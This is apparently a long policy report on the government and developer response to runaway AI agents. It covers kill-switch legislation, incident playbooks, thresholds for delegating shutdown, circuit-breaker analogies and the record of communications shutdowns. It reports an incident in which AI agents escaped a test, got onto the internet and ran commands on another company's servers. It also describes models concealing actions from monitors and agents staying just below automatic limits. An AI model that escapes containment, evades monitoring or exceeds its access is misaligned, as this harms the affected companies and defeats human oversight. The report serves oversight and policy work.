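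Under Practice 7, on recovery, companies should verify and strengthen containment before agents resume work, not just repair the latest flaw. The last three practices cover coordination with affected parties, notification of the government and public disclosure.

### What the practices offer victims

Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, argues that the guidance leaves victims dangerously exposed. The criticism is partly justified, because the agencies wrote mainly for organizations that train or evaluate agents, and most of the ten practices concern the developer's own systems. The organization under attack benefits directly from the reporting channel in practice 2 and from practice 8, but both depend on somebody knowing whose agent it is, which Hugging Face did not know for a week. A developer could follow all the advice on evidence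 and restarting while its victim, unaware of whose agent it was, was still calling the local police.

Advice for developers protects potential victims by making escapes rarer and shorter, but it gives little help to a company that finds an unknown agent on its servers and needs to decide what to disconnect.

Such a company could turn to CISA's advice on deliberate attacks. *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) covers criminals and spies who automate break-ins with AI agent tools such as PentAGI and HexStrike. By November 2026, CISA had responded to many cases in federal agencies, state and local governments and critical infrastructure. The agency finds that these tools let attackers work faster and reach more targets but do not introduce new methods of attack. It therefore recommends familiar defenses, including putting fewer systems on the open internet,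 fixing known flaws promptly, using login methods that resist phishing and giving each account only the permissions it needs.

CISA also wants defenders to contain intrusions faster. Eddy (2026), in *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions*, reports that its advice includes "advance authorization". That would mean deciding before an attack who may disconnect a server or disable an account. The advice would work equally well for the victim of a runaway agent, since the first steps are the same whether or not a person is directing the attack.

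### Plans for governments

A government needs its own plan for an incident that a developer cannot contain. The closest existing documents in the United States are general ones. CISA's *Federal Government Cybersecurity Incident and Vulnerability Response Playbooks* (2024) sets out when civilian federal agencies should respond to a cyber incident and when they must coordinate with and report to CISA. An agency could use these playbooks if an AI agent broke into its network, but they do not cover an incident inside an AI company.

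Researchers have proposed plans specifically for AI, but they disagree about what should trigger one. In a 2025 report for the research organization RAND, Somani and colleagues define loss of control as a failure of human oversight over an autonomous, general-purpose AI that leads to unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), from Apollo Research, a British organization that tests models for deception, grades events by severity and persistence, from "deviation" through "bounded" to "strict" loss of control. Gruetzemacher's response framework gives more weight to whether the system is malfunctioning or actively resisting its operators.

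*Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) proposes triggering safety measures before any incident occurs. Chinese emergency management, which the authorities are extending to AI, has four phases: prevention, warning, response and recovery. For the first two, the paper proposes a method that Western developers already use in their safety policies. Developers would test each model for dangerous capabilities before release, and the results would determine which prearranged safety measures apply.

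These differences would matter in practice. By the definitions in the US practices, the failed breakout of May 8 was at least a near miss, and the unauthorized internet access of May 26 was a control incident. Under RAND's definition, a government might reasonably have waited through the whole attack on Hugging Face, because it was serious but not catastrophic. On Apollo's scale, the attack would probably count as a deviation, the lowest grade. A plan that starts from capability tests has a different problem, because OpenAI's agents escaped during such a test.

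A playbook should probably set a low threshold for notifying the government and a high one for letting it take over the response. Reports of near misses can help officials notice patterns across companies, but directing the response to every near miss would soon take up all their time.

The proposals also differ on who leads. The US practices leave the developer in charge and expect it to inform the government, though the law doesn't require this. Apollo focuses heavily on decisions that developers and their customers make beforehand about where to deploy a model, which tools to give it and what it may do without permission. Gruetzemacher wants a responsible official to authorize each step against a system that resists control. In China the state directs the emergency system, and developers would supply its tests and prepared measures.

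Part of this disagreement comes from planning for different moments. In the first hour, only the developer or the company hosting the model can find the right machines and stop them. Once copies are running on computers owned by companies in several countries, the developer has no power over most of those computers, and someone with public authority has to coordinate the response. A workable plan would specify when the lead passes from the company to the public authority. The July attack lasted days and involved at least four companies, yet OpenAI and Hugging Face handled it largely by themselves.

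### What is in force

Much of what these documents describe does not exist yet or binds nobody.

| Measure | Status |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's paging of staff at any hour, and the pause after 30 minutes | In use, according to the company's August 2026 report |
| OpenAI's automatic termination when nobody answers | Under construction at the time of that report |
| OpenAI's severity triggers and decision rights for misaligned behavior | Under development at the time of that report |
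| The ten practices of NIST, NSA and CISA | Published in October 2026, voluntary |
| CISA's general cyber playbooks | In use for civilian federal agencies, not specific to AI |
| CISA's advice on attacks with AI agents | Published on November 30, 2026, as recommendations |
| Plans from RAND, Apollo Research and Gruetzemacher | Proposals |
| Capability tests as part of Chinese emergency planning | A proposal, within a state system that the authorities are extending to AI |

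No published data yet show that any of these plans has shortened the response to an AI incident. OpenAI has estimated how early its current monitoring would have paged staff, but that estimate covers only detection.

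## Who may order an AI system to be shut down, and should that power be delegated in advance?

OpenAI's staff needed no government order to stop the ExploitGym runs on July 19, because a developer can switch off its own models at any time. A government power to order a shutdown matters when the developer refuses, hesitates, or takes the danger to outsiders too lightly.

In early December 2026, most powers to order an AI system shut down are still proposals. The US federal government relies on cooperation. Executive Order 14409 of June 2 creates a voluntary review of advanced models before release and disclaims mandatory licensing, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *When the Models Move Faster Than the Rules*. Laws with other purposes can also stop a model. US export controls took Anthropic's Fable 5 offline in June, and some governments have powers over communications networks. Neither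 was designed for an AI system that its operators cannot control.

### The powers compared

The most detailed proposal is the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), which Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives on July 23. It would require large AI companies to keep a working means of stopping their models and let the Secretary of Homeland Security, whose department includes CISA, order them to use it. The bill covers models that cost more than $100 million in computing to develop, if the company offers them to others and earned at least $500 million from them in the previous calendar year.

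In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed "last-resort powers" over data centers and AI systems in the UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*. Lord Clement-Jones and Baroness Kidron then proposed a longer version in the House of Lords, listed in the UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026).

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed an AI kill switch in 2024 and revived the idea two years later (Kuang, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, 2026). In September, he asked for expert advice on one in *Executive Order N-9-26* (State of California, 2026). The resulting recommendations would authorize the state to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, according to *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California,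 2026).

Only the European Union has a shutdown power in force. Under Article 93 of the AI Act, the European Commission may require the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it.

| | US bill | UK amendments | California proposal | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A finding that a "covered incident" has occurred | Reasonable grounds to believe that AI has helped compromise an important network, with catastrophic risk | An emergency in which the company refuses to act | The Commission considers a restriction necessary and appropriate |
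| Who decides | Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through CISA's director | Secretary of State, the responsible minister | The state; no office named | European Commission |
| Consultation | Secretary of Commerce and Director of National Intelligence | None required | None specified | The provider, normally with at least ten working days to respond, less if urgent |
| Appeal | To the Secretary within 48 hours; to a federal appeals court within 60 days | High Court, for enforcement steps | None specified | EU courts |
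| Penalty | Up to $20 million a day for defying an order | Up to two years in prison for failing to prepare for one (Lords version) | None specified | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Status | In a House committee | Proposals | Recommendations | Enforceable since August 2, 2026 |

The EU's power applies to the sale of models, so a company that withdraws one from the European market may still run it in its own laboratory, where the July incident began. The Act also exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, except for testing in real-world conditions. It is unclear whether that exception covers a closed test that breaks out onto the internet. The ten days' notice suits a dispute over whether a product meets the rules. The Commission may skip the notice in an urgent case, but it would still have to work out what the model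 was doing.

The British minister would have more freedom, because "reasonable grounds to believe" is a lower standard than a finding that something has happened, and the minister would not have to consult anyone first. But the minister would have to report to Parliament within seven days and try to arrange a debate. The amendments would only allow the government to create this power later by regulation, so a government that disliked the idea could choose not to create it.

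The UK Parliament list is also loosely drafted in places. The prison sentence applies to companies that fail to install shutdown equipment, keep a secure channel to the minister, hold exercises or follow the rules for restarting, but it does not expressly apply to a company that ignores the shutdown direction. The right to go to the High Court applies to enforcement steps, such as closing premises, and the Lords version cites the wrong subsection for that right.

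Computer Weekly's *MPs propose 'kill switch' to shut down rogue AI systems* reports that the British government had not endorsed Sobel's plan, which 11 other MPs and the campaign group Control AI supported. The Commons evidently did not adopt the clause, since Clement-Jones and Kidron proposed it again in the Lords. The government's own amendment of October 19 is about learning how AI security incidents happen and preventing repeats, with detailed rules to follow after consultation, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. The bill already allows directions to individual companies on national security grounds, which might cover some of the same cases.

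California's proposal is the least complete, but it addresses slow reporting. It would cut the deadline for reporting a critical safety incident from 15 days to 48 hours and require developers to demonstrate that they can shut down their models, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026). The current state law, SB 53, has weaker requirements. Unlike the bill Newsom vetoed, it did not require developers to keep the technical ability to shut a model down, according to a 2025 California State Assembly analysis.

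California legislators can introduce a bill from December 7, and the governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, has said he wants "real shutdown authority" in law. Congress could limit such a state law. As introduced, a separate federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, would stop states from adding new incident-reporting duties, but one of its sponsors has since outlined a version that keeps stricter state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

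### How fast could a US order arrive?

Under the Kill Switch Act, the Secretary can issue an order only after determining that a covered incident has occurred. There are four kinds:

- someone or something sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut down a model;
- a model does something unintended that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in damage;
- a model conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
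- a model pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

Only one of the four requires any harm. The government could therefore act on a model that had evaded monitoring but had not yet hurt anyone, which is a great improvement on laws that require reporting only after death or damage. It could not act on a credible warning alone. The bill addresses credible risk in its instructions to CISA, which must consider, when it writes the rules on shutdown equipment, requiring companies to be able to throttle, restrict or suspend a model as the risk rises. A company might then be able to respond to a warning while the government still had to wait for an incident.

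Usually only the developer has the evidence needed to establish that a model concealed something or pursued the wrong goal. The U.S. House of Representatives bill gives the developer 15 days to report an incident after becoming aware of it. If OpenAI had taken all 15 days after the July 19 alert, the report would have arrived on August 3, five days after the company shut down the last checkpoint. If the period had started on June 27, when staff found agents probing the research network, the report would have been due on July 12, a day after the agents ran their first command at Hugging Face.

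Under a 48-hour reporting deadline like California's, a report on the July 19 alert would have been due on July 21. By then OpenAI had stopped the test runs but had not yet shut down the model everywhere, so an official could at least have asked what was still running.

The Secretary must also consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, though neither has a veto. The bill sets no time limit for the consultation and has no provision for cases where one of them cannot be reached. Consultation might take ten minutes if the three offices have already agreed on who answers the phone at night and what evidence they need, and most of a day if they haven't.

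After the order, a company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the order stays in force meanwhile. The Secretary has five days to reply, and silence counts as a refusal. This prevents a company from keeping a dangerous model running while it contests the order, but a company with a harmless model could lose a week of business before getting an answer from the same official who made the mistake. The appeals court offers an independent review and might suspend an order sooner, but the bill sets no deadline for its decision.

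The penalty of $20 million for each day of defiance is large enough to deter defiance, since it equals about two weeks' revenue from a model at the $500 million revenue threshold. But the Secretary can impose it only after notice and an opportunity for a hearing, so the penalty cannot itself shut a system down. The bill also lets the Secretary ask the Attorney General to seek a court order.

### Would the July incident have counted?

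The bill probably would not have covered the attack on Hugging Face, for two reasons that Broadband Breakfast points out. A covered incident must happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", but the attack began inside a test. The bill also covers only models that a company offers to others, and OpenAI had not released the research model that carried out most of the attack.

The testing exclusion leaves some room for argument. The bill defines red-teaming as structured testing "in a controlled environment", and an environment is no longer controlled once its agents are running commands on another company's servers. The Department of Homeland Security could claim that the test legally ended when the agents got out. OpenAI could reply that ExploitGym was still "other structured testing", a phrase that the bill does not define. It would be reasonable for a court to decide this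 question, but bad to have to face it during an emergency.

The coverage rules are harder to get around. GPT-5.6 Sol, which took part in the attack, was on sale, but the revenue test is based on revenue from the previous calendar year. If the test is read literally, a model first sold in March has no revenue for the previous year and stays outside the law until January at the earliest. New models would escape the emergency power during the months when people know least about them. The bill lets CISA update the definitions of covered companies and technology, so CISA could fix this by rule. The bill does not let CISA update the definition of an incident, which contains the exclusion for tests.

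Lieu and Moran introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the breach, but the text on Lieu's website is date-stamped July 13, eight days before the disclosure, which suggests that they did not write it in response. The exclusion makes sense for a situation its drafters could have had in mind, in which a company tries to provoke bad behavior safely and should not have to fear a federal order if it succeeds. A narrower exclusion that applied only while the system and its effects stayed inside the test environment would still protect such tests.

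The bill was in the House Homeland Security Committee in late November. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends in early January. Otherwise he will have to introduce it again.

### When it pays to let a junior official decide

Suppose an alarm goes off and nobody knows whether it is real. Stopping the system costs F in lost service and work. If the alarm is real, stopping now avoids a loss of L. When the probability that the alarm is real is p, stopping saves pL on average and costs F, so it is worthwhile if

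p > F/L.

With F at $5 million and L at $200 million, the threshold is 2.5%. An official who waits until an incident is more likely than not has waited far too long. (The formula for OpenAI's 30-minute rule gives nearly the same figure, 2.4%. It counts the cost of a pause only when the alarm is false, while this one assumes that customers lose the service either way.)

The result depends on F, which could be very large for a popular model. If hospitals and banks rely on the service and a stop costs $100 million, the threshold rises to 50%. Above $200 million, stopping would do more damage than the incident, even if the alarm were certainly real. The Kill Switch Act requires CISA, when it writes its rules, to consider both the danger to critical infrastructure and measures that move customers to a backup system or an earlier version of the model. A tested backup lowers F, which makes it reasonable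 to stop on weaker evidence.

A low threshold favors delegation, because it takes less expertise to see that an alarm has a 3% chance of being real than to establish exactly what happened. But a junior official may still judge less well than a senior one. In this invented example, 100 alarms arrive over some years, and five are real. The junior official acts at once, while the senior official acts later but stops fewer systems by mistake.

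| | Junior official | Senior official |
|---|---|---|
| Real incidents stopped | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Systems stopped by mistake | 30 of 95 | 5 of 95 |
| Cost of all stops, at $5 million each | $175 million | $50 million |
| Loss avoided | $1 billion | $1 billion, less the damage during the wait |

The junior official's mistakes cost an extra $125 million, or $25 million for each real incident. Delegation is worthwhile if waiting for the senior official would add more than $25 million of damage per incident. If an incident does $10 million of damage an hour, the break-even wait is two and a half hours.

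At these prices, missing one real incident costs as much as stopping 40 harmless systems. If the junior official overlooks one of the five real incidents, the break-even wait rises to 6.4 hours. Whoever receives the power should therefore have clear instructions to use it when in doubt, and some protection from blame afterwards.

Officials can be protected too much from blame, since they do not bear the losses from the shutdowns they order. An agency criticized only for the incidents it fails to prevent will order too many shutdowns. The British amendments partly address this by allowing the High Court to order compensation. The US bill provides no compensation, but it requires the Secretary to explain every order to Congress.

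The best candidates for delegation are small steps that staff can easily undo. A duty officer at CISA might be allowed to order a company to suspend one account or throttle a model for four hours, while only the Secretary could close a whole service. If the four-hour throttle cost $500,000 and gave senior officials enough time to extend it when the alarm proved real, the threshold in the example would fall to 0.25%. The time limit also reduces the harm from a bad decision, because a senior official must approve any extension.

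None of the American or British texts sets up anything like this. The US bill leaves the order to the Secretary, acting through CISA's director. The British amendments let the minister designate another person, who could turn systems off or close premises, but only on a reasonable belief that a company has broken its duty to prepare or is about to break it. The American offices could still save time without a change to the bill by naming duty officers and agreeing in advance which facts would justify an order.

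### What happened when stock exchanges automated the decision

Stock exchanges go further and halt trading under a preset rule, so nobody has to approve or justify a halt. US exchanges adopted market-wide circuit breakers after the crash of October 19, 1987, when the Dow Jones index lost 22.6% in a day. Under the present rules, trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7% below the previous day's close, and again if the fall reaches 13%. A fall of 20% ends trading for the day. The 15-minute halts do not apply in the last 35 minutes of the trading day.

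In March 2020, as the pandemic spread, the 7% rule stopped trading on four days: March 9, 12, 16 and 18. On the first three days, prices kept falling after the halt, and the index closed down 7.6%, 9.5% and 12.0%. On March 18 it recovered to close down 5.2%. It never reached the 13% level. A working group of exchanges and trading firms reviewed the halts and concluded in 2021 that they had worked as intended.

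The evidence for that conclusion is limited. The halts happened quickly and trading resumed in an orderly way, so the mechanism works. It is much harder to tell whether the halts made the crash less severe, because there was no comparable market without them and the Federal Reserve was intervening heavily in the same weeks. The exchanges were also reviewing their own rules.

Better evidence comes from May 6, 2010, when US share prices collapsed and recovered within about half an hour. The market-wide circuit breaker then required a 10% fall and was never triggered. At 2:45 p.m., a separate automatic mechanism at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused the main S&P 500 futures contract for five seconds. In their joint report on the crash, US regulators found that selling pressure eased during the pause, and that prices stabilized and began to recover soon after trading resumed. This is a single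 case, but the recovery closely followed the pause, and no person could have made the decision fast enough.

China had a much worse experience. In January 2016 its exchanges introduced a 15-minute halt after a 5% fall and closure for the day after 7%. Trading ended early on two of the first four days, the second time within half an hour of opening, and the authorities then suspended the system. The two thresholds were so close that investors who saw the first halt had good reason to sell before the second. Chen, Petukhov, Wang and Xing model this effect mathematically in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, where the existence of a breaker makes prices more volatile and a halt more likely.

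An AI company could use the same design for some failures. Software can track spending, the number of running copies and connections to unapproved addresses, and a rule could suspend a test when one of them passes a limit. But many signs of an AI incident are open to interpretation, whereas a stock index is a single public number that everyone accepts. Unlike a share price, an AI agent that knew the limit might also evade the rule by staying just below it, and an attacker who knew it could exceed it deliberately to knock out a rival's service. These two risks are a good reason to follow Gruetzemacher in using automatic breakers mainly for accidents.

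Restarting an AI system also differs from restarting a market. Trading can resume after 15 minutes because the halt has given people time to think. A halt gives an AI agent no reason to change its behavior, and when OpenAI resumed its evaluations on July 7, agents were back on the internet within hours. An automatic stop for an AI system should therefore last until a person has looked at the cause, which makes each false alarm more disruptive than a market halt.

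### Copies that no order reaches

An order to a developer cannot stop a copy of its model running on a stolen machine or recall weights that people have already downloaded. Hugging Face ran GLM-5.2 on its own computers in July. If that model had misbehaved, a government order to its developer, Z.ai, would not have stopped it. The Kill Switch Act mostly does not apply to such models, because it covers companies that offer a model through a hosted service or something similar.

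In ITPro's *An AI kill switch 'only solves half the problem' with national security* (2026), Mark Boost, head of the British cloud company Civo, supports emergency powers but argues that they solve only half of Britain's security problem while the country depends on foreign technology companies. His company would gain from the "UK-built" purchasing policy he wants alongside those powers, but he is right that a British minister can't easily switch off a data center in Virginia.

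The power to order a shutdown has these limits, but it would still be useful in many cases. In July the agents ran commands on Hugging Face's servers, while the models that chose those commands ran at OpenAI. Stopping the models at OpenAI would have stopped new commands everywhere at once, although responders would still have had to deal with stolen passwords and any programs already installed. The same is true of any agent that depends on a model its developer hosts, wherever the computers it breaks into are. Once an agent has copied the model's weights elsewhere, the developer can no longer stop it this way, so a shutdown order is most useful in the hours before that happens.

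The British amendments could cover some copies of AI models that the American bill cannot, because they apply to data centers as well as AI companies. A minister could order a data center in Britain to stop running a stolen or downloaded model, no matter who made it. But someone would first have to find out which building the model was in, and unless the operator could isolate the right machines, stopping it would also shut down everyone else's services in that building.

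## What happened where governments already had the power to shut down communications networks?

Many governments have standing authority to cut off telephone or internet service in an emergency. An official signs the order, which usually goes to the companies that run the network, sometimes through a police or security office. Some orders have taken effect within minutes. Governments have also used the power against protesters and to stop pupils from cheating in exams.

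| Power | Who decides | How the order reaches the network | Known speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 706, United States | The president | A proclamation, then an order to companies | No use in modern times |
| SOP 303, United States | A state's homeland security adviser or the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) | A federal center authenticates the order and notifies phone companies | No published times |
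| San Francisco's transit agency, 2011 | Its interim general manager | The agency switches off its own equipment | Proposed in the morning, in effect by 4 p.m. |
| Egypt, 2011 | The national government | Instructions to each internet provider | Five large providers offline within 13 minutes |
| India | The top home affairs official, national or state | A senior police officer delivers the order to telecom companies | Urgent orders take effect before that official confirms them |

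### Two American powers

Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934, now *Title 47—Telecommunications § 606*, contains the broadest American power to shut down communications networks. It lets the president close any "facility or station for wire communication" after proclaiming a state or threat of war, and radio stations after proclaiming any "national emergency". The president has delegated much of this power to the director of the White House science office, who can use it once the president has issued the proclamation.

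JURIST's *No Congressional Approval Needed* (2025) criticizes the Act for leaving "war" and "national emergency" undefined and for giving Congress no oversight. The second criticism is slightly overstated, because Congress can end a closure of wire facilities by a resolution of both houses. But the Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that Congress generally cannot overrule the executive with a resolution that the president cannot veto, so this check might not survive a legal challenge.

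The statute is also old. It provides for compensation when the government uses or controls a facility, but doesn't mention any when it only closes one. A company that defies an order usually faces a fine of at most $5,000, compared with $20 million a day under the proposed AI Kill Switch Act. Laura West, writing for Georgetown University's national security law journal, argues that existing powers are "wholly inadequate" for isolating computers or parts of a network during a massive cyberattack.

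No president has used section 706's emergency powers over communications networks in modern history, according to *The Preventing Unwarranted Communications Shutdowns Act*, a summary by Rep. Eshoo's office of a bill to limit the section. President Wilson did take over the country's radio stations during the First World War under an earlier law, as Opderbeck notes in *Does the Communications Act of 1934 contain a hidden Internet kill switch?* (2013). Congress did not pass Eshoo's bill, which would have canceled any order after 48 hours unless three-fifths of both houses approved it. It also did not pass the *Unplug the Internet Kill Switch Act of 2020*, which would have repealed the shutdown powers.

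Standard Operating Procedure 303 (SOP 303) covers mobile networks and was created in response to a 2005 shutdown in New York. After the London transport bombings that July, US authorities cut mobile service in four New York road tunnels in case of similar attacks. They warned neither the phone companies nor the public, which caused disorder, according to NSTAC's *Termination of Cellular Networks During Emergency Situations*. NSTAC is a committee that advises the president on telecommunications security.

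The government approved SOP 303 in March 2006. A state's homeland security adviser or DHS's operations center decides on a shutdown. The National Coordinating Center, a federal office that works with phone companies, asks questions to test whether the shutdown is necessary, authenticates the request and notifies the companies. The process for restoring service is similar.

This should let a phone company act faster, because it does not have to work out whether the person demanding a shutdown really speaks for the government. The questions take time, but they give a second office a chance to catch a mistake. Bankston (2012), in comments for the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American civil liberties group, objected that the procedure provides for no judicial review before or after a shutdown.

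### Three hours without phones in San Francisco

On August 11, 2011, BART, the San Francisco area's rail agency, cut mobile service in four stations for three hours to disrupt a protest over the death of Charles Hill, a homeless man whom a BART officer had shot and killed the month before. BART's spokesman had suggested the cut that morning. The transit police took the idea to the interim general manager, who approved it and then told the board, according to the spokesman's email in the San Francisco Bay Guardian's *After ordering phones censored, BART spokesperson took vacation during protest*. Service went off at 4 p.m., by EFF-Austin's account. BART owned the underground network, so it could cut service without going through the phone companies or SOP 303.

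BART said in its statement on the cut that the organizers planned to use phones to coordinate and to track police, and that crowded platforms could become dangerous. The concern about crowding was reasonable at rush hour, but the cut also stopped all the other passengers in those stations from calling for help. Elinson (2011) reported in *Proposed BART Policy* that it brought worldwide criticism and weeks of further protests.

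BART's decision to cut service was quick because the agency had no written rule on when it could do so and needed no outside approval. A playbook would have helped mainly by slowing the decision.

After the August protest, BART's *Extraordinary circumstances only for cell phone interruptions* announced a policy that requires "strong evidence of imminent unlawful activity" that threatens people's safety before service can be cut. CBS News reported that, at the Federal Communications Commission's suggestion, the policy also requires the safety benefits of a cut to outweigh its safety risks. Officials told Elinson that they would not cut service for a protest like the one in August. But BART's *Proposed Cell Service Interruption Policy* also allowed a cut to prevent "substantial disruption of public transit service", which is close to how BART had described that protest.

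California's legislature added a stronger check in 2013. Public bodies in the state now need a court order to interrupt communications service. If lives are in immediate danger and there is no time to get an order, officials may act first but must apply to a court within six hours.

### The fight to read SOP 303

The BART cut led the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group, to ask DHS in July 2012 for the text of SOP 303 and its list of questions. By EPIC's account, DHS first replied that it could not find the records. It later found the document and refused to release it.

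EPIC sued and won in the district court in November 2013. DHS had argued that publication could endanger anyone near a bomb, but the judge held that it had to identify the people at risk more specifically. The appeals court disagreed in February 2015. According to the summary in Justia's *Electronic Privacy Info. v. DHS* (2015), an agency may withhold law enforcement records whose release could reasonably be expected to endanger "any individual", and it does not have to specify who is at risk. DHS released a redacted version of the procedure that July, nine years after approving it. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in January 2016.

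DHS had a reasonable argument for keeping the technical details secret, since a bomber who knew the questions might be able to fake a shutdown request or work around one. The same argument is a weak reason for hiding who can order a shutdown, how long it can last, or how often officials have used the power.

### How Egypt disconnected itself

On the night of January 27, 2011, with mass protests against President Hosni Mubarak planned for the next day, the Egyptian government ordered internet providers to disconnect. Renesys, a company that monitored internet traffic, saw Telecom Egypt withdraw its routes (the announcements that tell other networks how to reach it) shortly after midnight in Cairo. Four other large providers followed within 13 minutes. Renesys thought the staggered timing looked as if the providers had been phoned one after another. The mobile operator Vodafone said Egyptian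 law required it to comply with an order to suspend service.

Egypt could shut down its networks quickly because a handful of companies carried most of the traffic and already had a legal duty to obey. Carrying out the shutdown took 13 minutes, but how long officials spent deciding beforehand is unknown. One provider, Noor, stayed online for three more days.

Service returned on February 2, and Mubarak resigned nine days later. The political scientist Navid Hassanpour argues in *Media Disruption and Revolutionary Unrest* (2014) that the blackout spread the protests to more parts of Cairo, partly because people who could no longer follow events from home went out to see for themselves. The evidence is suggestive, but organizers had already planned a large protest for January 28, and it is hard to know how far it would have spread without the blackout.

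In May 2011 an Egyptian court fined Mubarak and two former ministers 540 million Egyptian pounds for the shutdown. A higher court overturned the fine in 2018.

### India's safeguards in practice

India is a better test of safeguards because it has detailed rules on shutdowns and a long record of using them. Rules from 2017 let the top home affairs official of the national or a state government suspend telecom services in a public emergency or for public safety. If that official is unavailable, a designated senior official may issue the order, but it lapses unless the home affairs official confirms it within 24 hours. The order must give reasons, and a committee of senior officials must review it within five working days.

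On paper, this is a good design for a delegated emergency power, because a lower-ranking official can act at once and service resumes by default unless someone more senior approves the shutdown.

The Supreme Court added to these rules in January 2020, in a case that the newspaper editor Anuradha Bhasin brought over Kashmir. The authorities had cut phone and internet service there in August 2019, just before the government ended the region's autonomy. The court ruled that governments must publish their orders, keep any restriction proportionate and review it every seven working days, and that they may not suspend the internet indefinitely. Later that year the government limited each order to 15 days. New rules in November 2024 kept this limit and included the duty to publish.

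Each of these safeguards has a different record.

- **Publication.** Human Rights Watch and India's Internet Freedom Foundation reported in 2023 that 18 states had shut down the internet at least once in the three years after the ruling. Eleven of them had not published their orders.
- **Time limits.** In 2023 the state of Manipur kept mobile internet off for most of the time from May to December by renewing short orders one after another.
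- **Internal review.** When petitioners asked the Supreme Court in May 2020 to restore fast mobile internet in Kashmir, the court referred the question to a committee headed by the home ministry's top official. Fast service returned in February 2021, 18 months after the cut.
- **Written reasons.** Officials can satisfy this requirement by repeating that a shutdown protects public safety. A reason helps only if someone with the power to overrule the order reads it.

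The Bhasin ruling had some effect. About two weeks later, the authorities in Kashmir restored slow mobile data, though only for approved websites. People could also read and challenge the orders behind the restrictions.

Courts have had more effect when they have ordered the government to restore service. In December 2019 a high court ordered the Indian state of Assam to restore mobile internet, and service was back the next day. In Zimbabwe in January 2019, the High Court ruled that the minister who had ordered a shutdown had no legal authority to do so, and companies restored full access within hours. That case also shows the value of naming the office that holds the power. A court has to rule quickly to have this effect. West Africa's regional court declared a 2023 Senegalese shutdown unlawful only in 2025, long after service had returned.

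### What governments use the power for

The campaign group Access Now counted at least 313 shutdowns in 52 countries in 2025, up from 304 the year before (Rosson and Anthonio, 2026, *Rising Repression Meets Global Resistance*). Myanmar had 95 and India 65. Conflict was the most common trigger, with 125 shutdowns, followed by protests and political instability with 64, elections with 12 and exams with 11. Some shutdowns had more than one trigger.

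Access Now combines technical measurements with news reports and personal accounts, so it misses some shutdowns, especially in war zones. It also defines shutdowns broadly enough that the total includes 94 blocks of particular platforms, and the United States appears because TikTok was unavailable there for 14 hours in January 2025. But it counts all the cuts in one exam period as a single shutdown, so Iraq's six exam shutdowns consisted of 36 nationwide disruptions between May and September, plus 16 limited to the Kurdistan region.

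Other methods give very different totals. Surfshark, a company that sells tools for getting around censorship, counted only 81 new restrictions in 2025, according to TechRadar's *Internet censorship hit 'half the world's population' in 2025, Surfshark warns* (2026). None of these counts includes emergencies in which a government had the power to shut down the network but left it on, so they can't show how likely a government is to abuse that power.

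Governments publicly acknowledged only a third of the shutdowns that Access Now linked to protests. When they gave a reason, it was usually national security or public safety. Yet most of these shutdowns coincided with protests against the government or by opposition parties. Rosson and Anthonio also found 70 shutdowns that coincided with murder, torture, apparent war crimes or other grave abuses.

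Governments have a serious case for the power to shut down networks. A phone can set off a bomb, and false rumors on messaging apps have led to mob killings in India. In such an emergency, officials may not know who is dangerous, and a shutdown works even if they can't identify anyone. Even Eshoo's office, which wanted to restrict the power, accepted that a president might need it one day.

### Costs and results

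In 2011 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) put the direct cost of Egypt's five-day shutdown at about $90 million, or $18 million a day. A 2018 study by ICRIER, an Indian economic research institute, estimated that 16,315 hours of shutdowns in India between 2012 and 2017 cost about $3 billion, or roughly $186,000 an hour. Both figures depend on assumptions about how much economic activity requires a connection, and neither subtracts any damage the shutdowns prevented.

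Harm to people is harder to measure in money. The Internet Society (2026), a nonprofit that supports an open internet, warns that restricting communications can put people's health and safety at risk. Rosson and Anthonio report that shutdowns in Myanmar severely hampered rescue work after the March 2025 earthquake, which killed more than 2,000 people. They also cite the Congolese city of Goma, where the authorities cut the internet during heavy fighting in January 2025. A UN humanitarian official said that aid workers there could do much less without it.

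The evidence mostly suggests that shutdowns do not reduce violence. Jan Rydzak's *Of Blackouts and Bandhs* (2019) found that shutdowns in India tended to precede an increase in violent protest, while their effect on peaceful protest was unclear. Rydzak suggests this is because peaceful protest needs more coordination than a riot does. Officials also tend to cut service where they expect trouble, which could explain part of the pattern. Anita Gohdes's *Pulling the Plug* (2015) found that government forces in Syria killed more people during network blackouts, which suggests that a blackout may help a government that wants to use force.

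A government could improve on this evidence by keeping records of its own shutdowns. In December 2021 an Indian parliamentary committee found that neither the home ministry nor the telecoms department kept such records, and that the government had not studied whether shutdowns worked.

### Could an internet shutdown contain a runaway AI?

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a RAND paper by Vermeer (2025), examines ways to respond to an AI system that has spread, or probably will spread, around the world and is about to cause a catastrophe. One option is a global internet shutdown that the United States carries out alone and at short notice. Vermeer describes three ways to attempt it.

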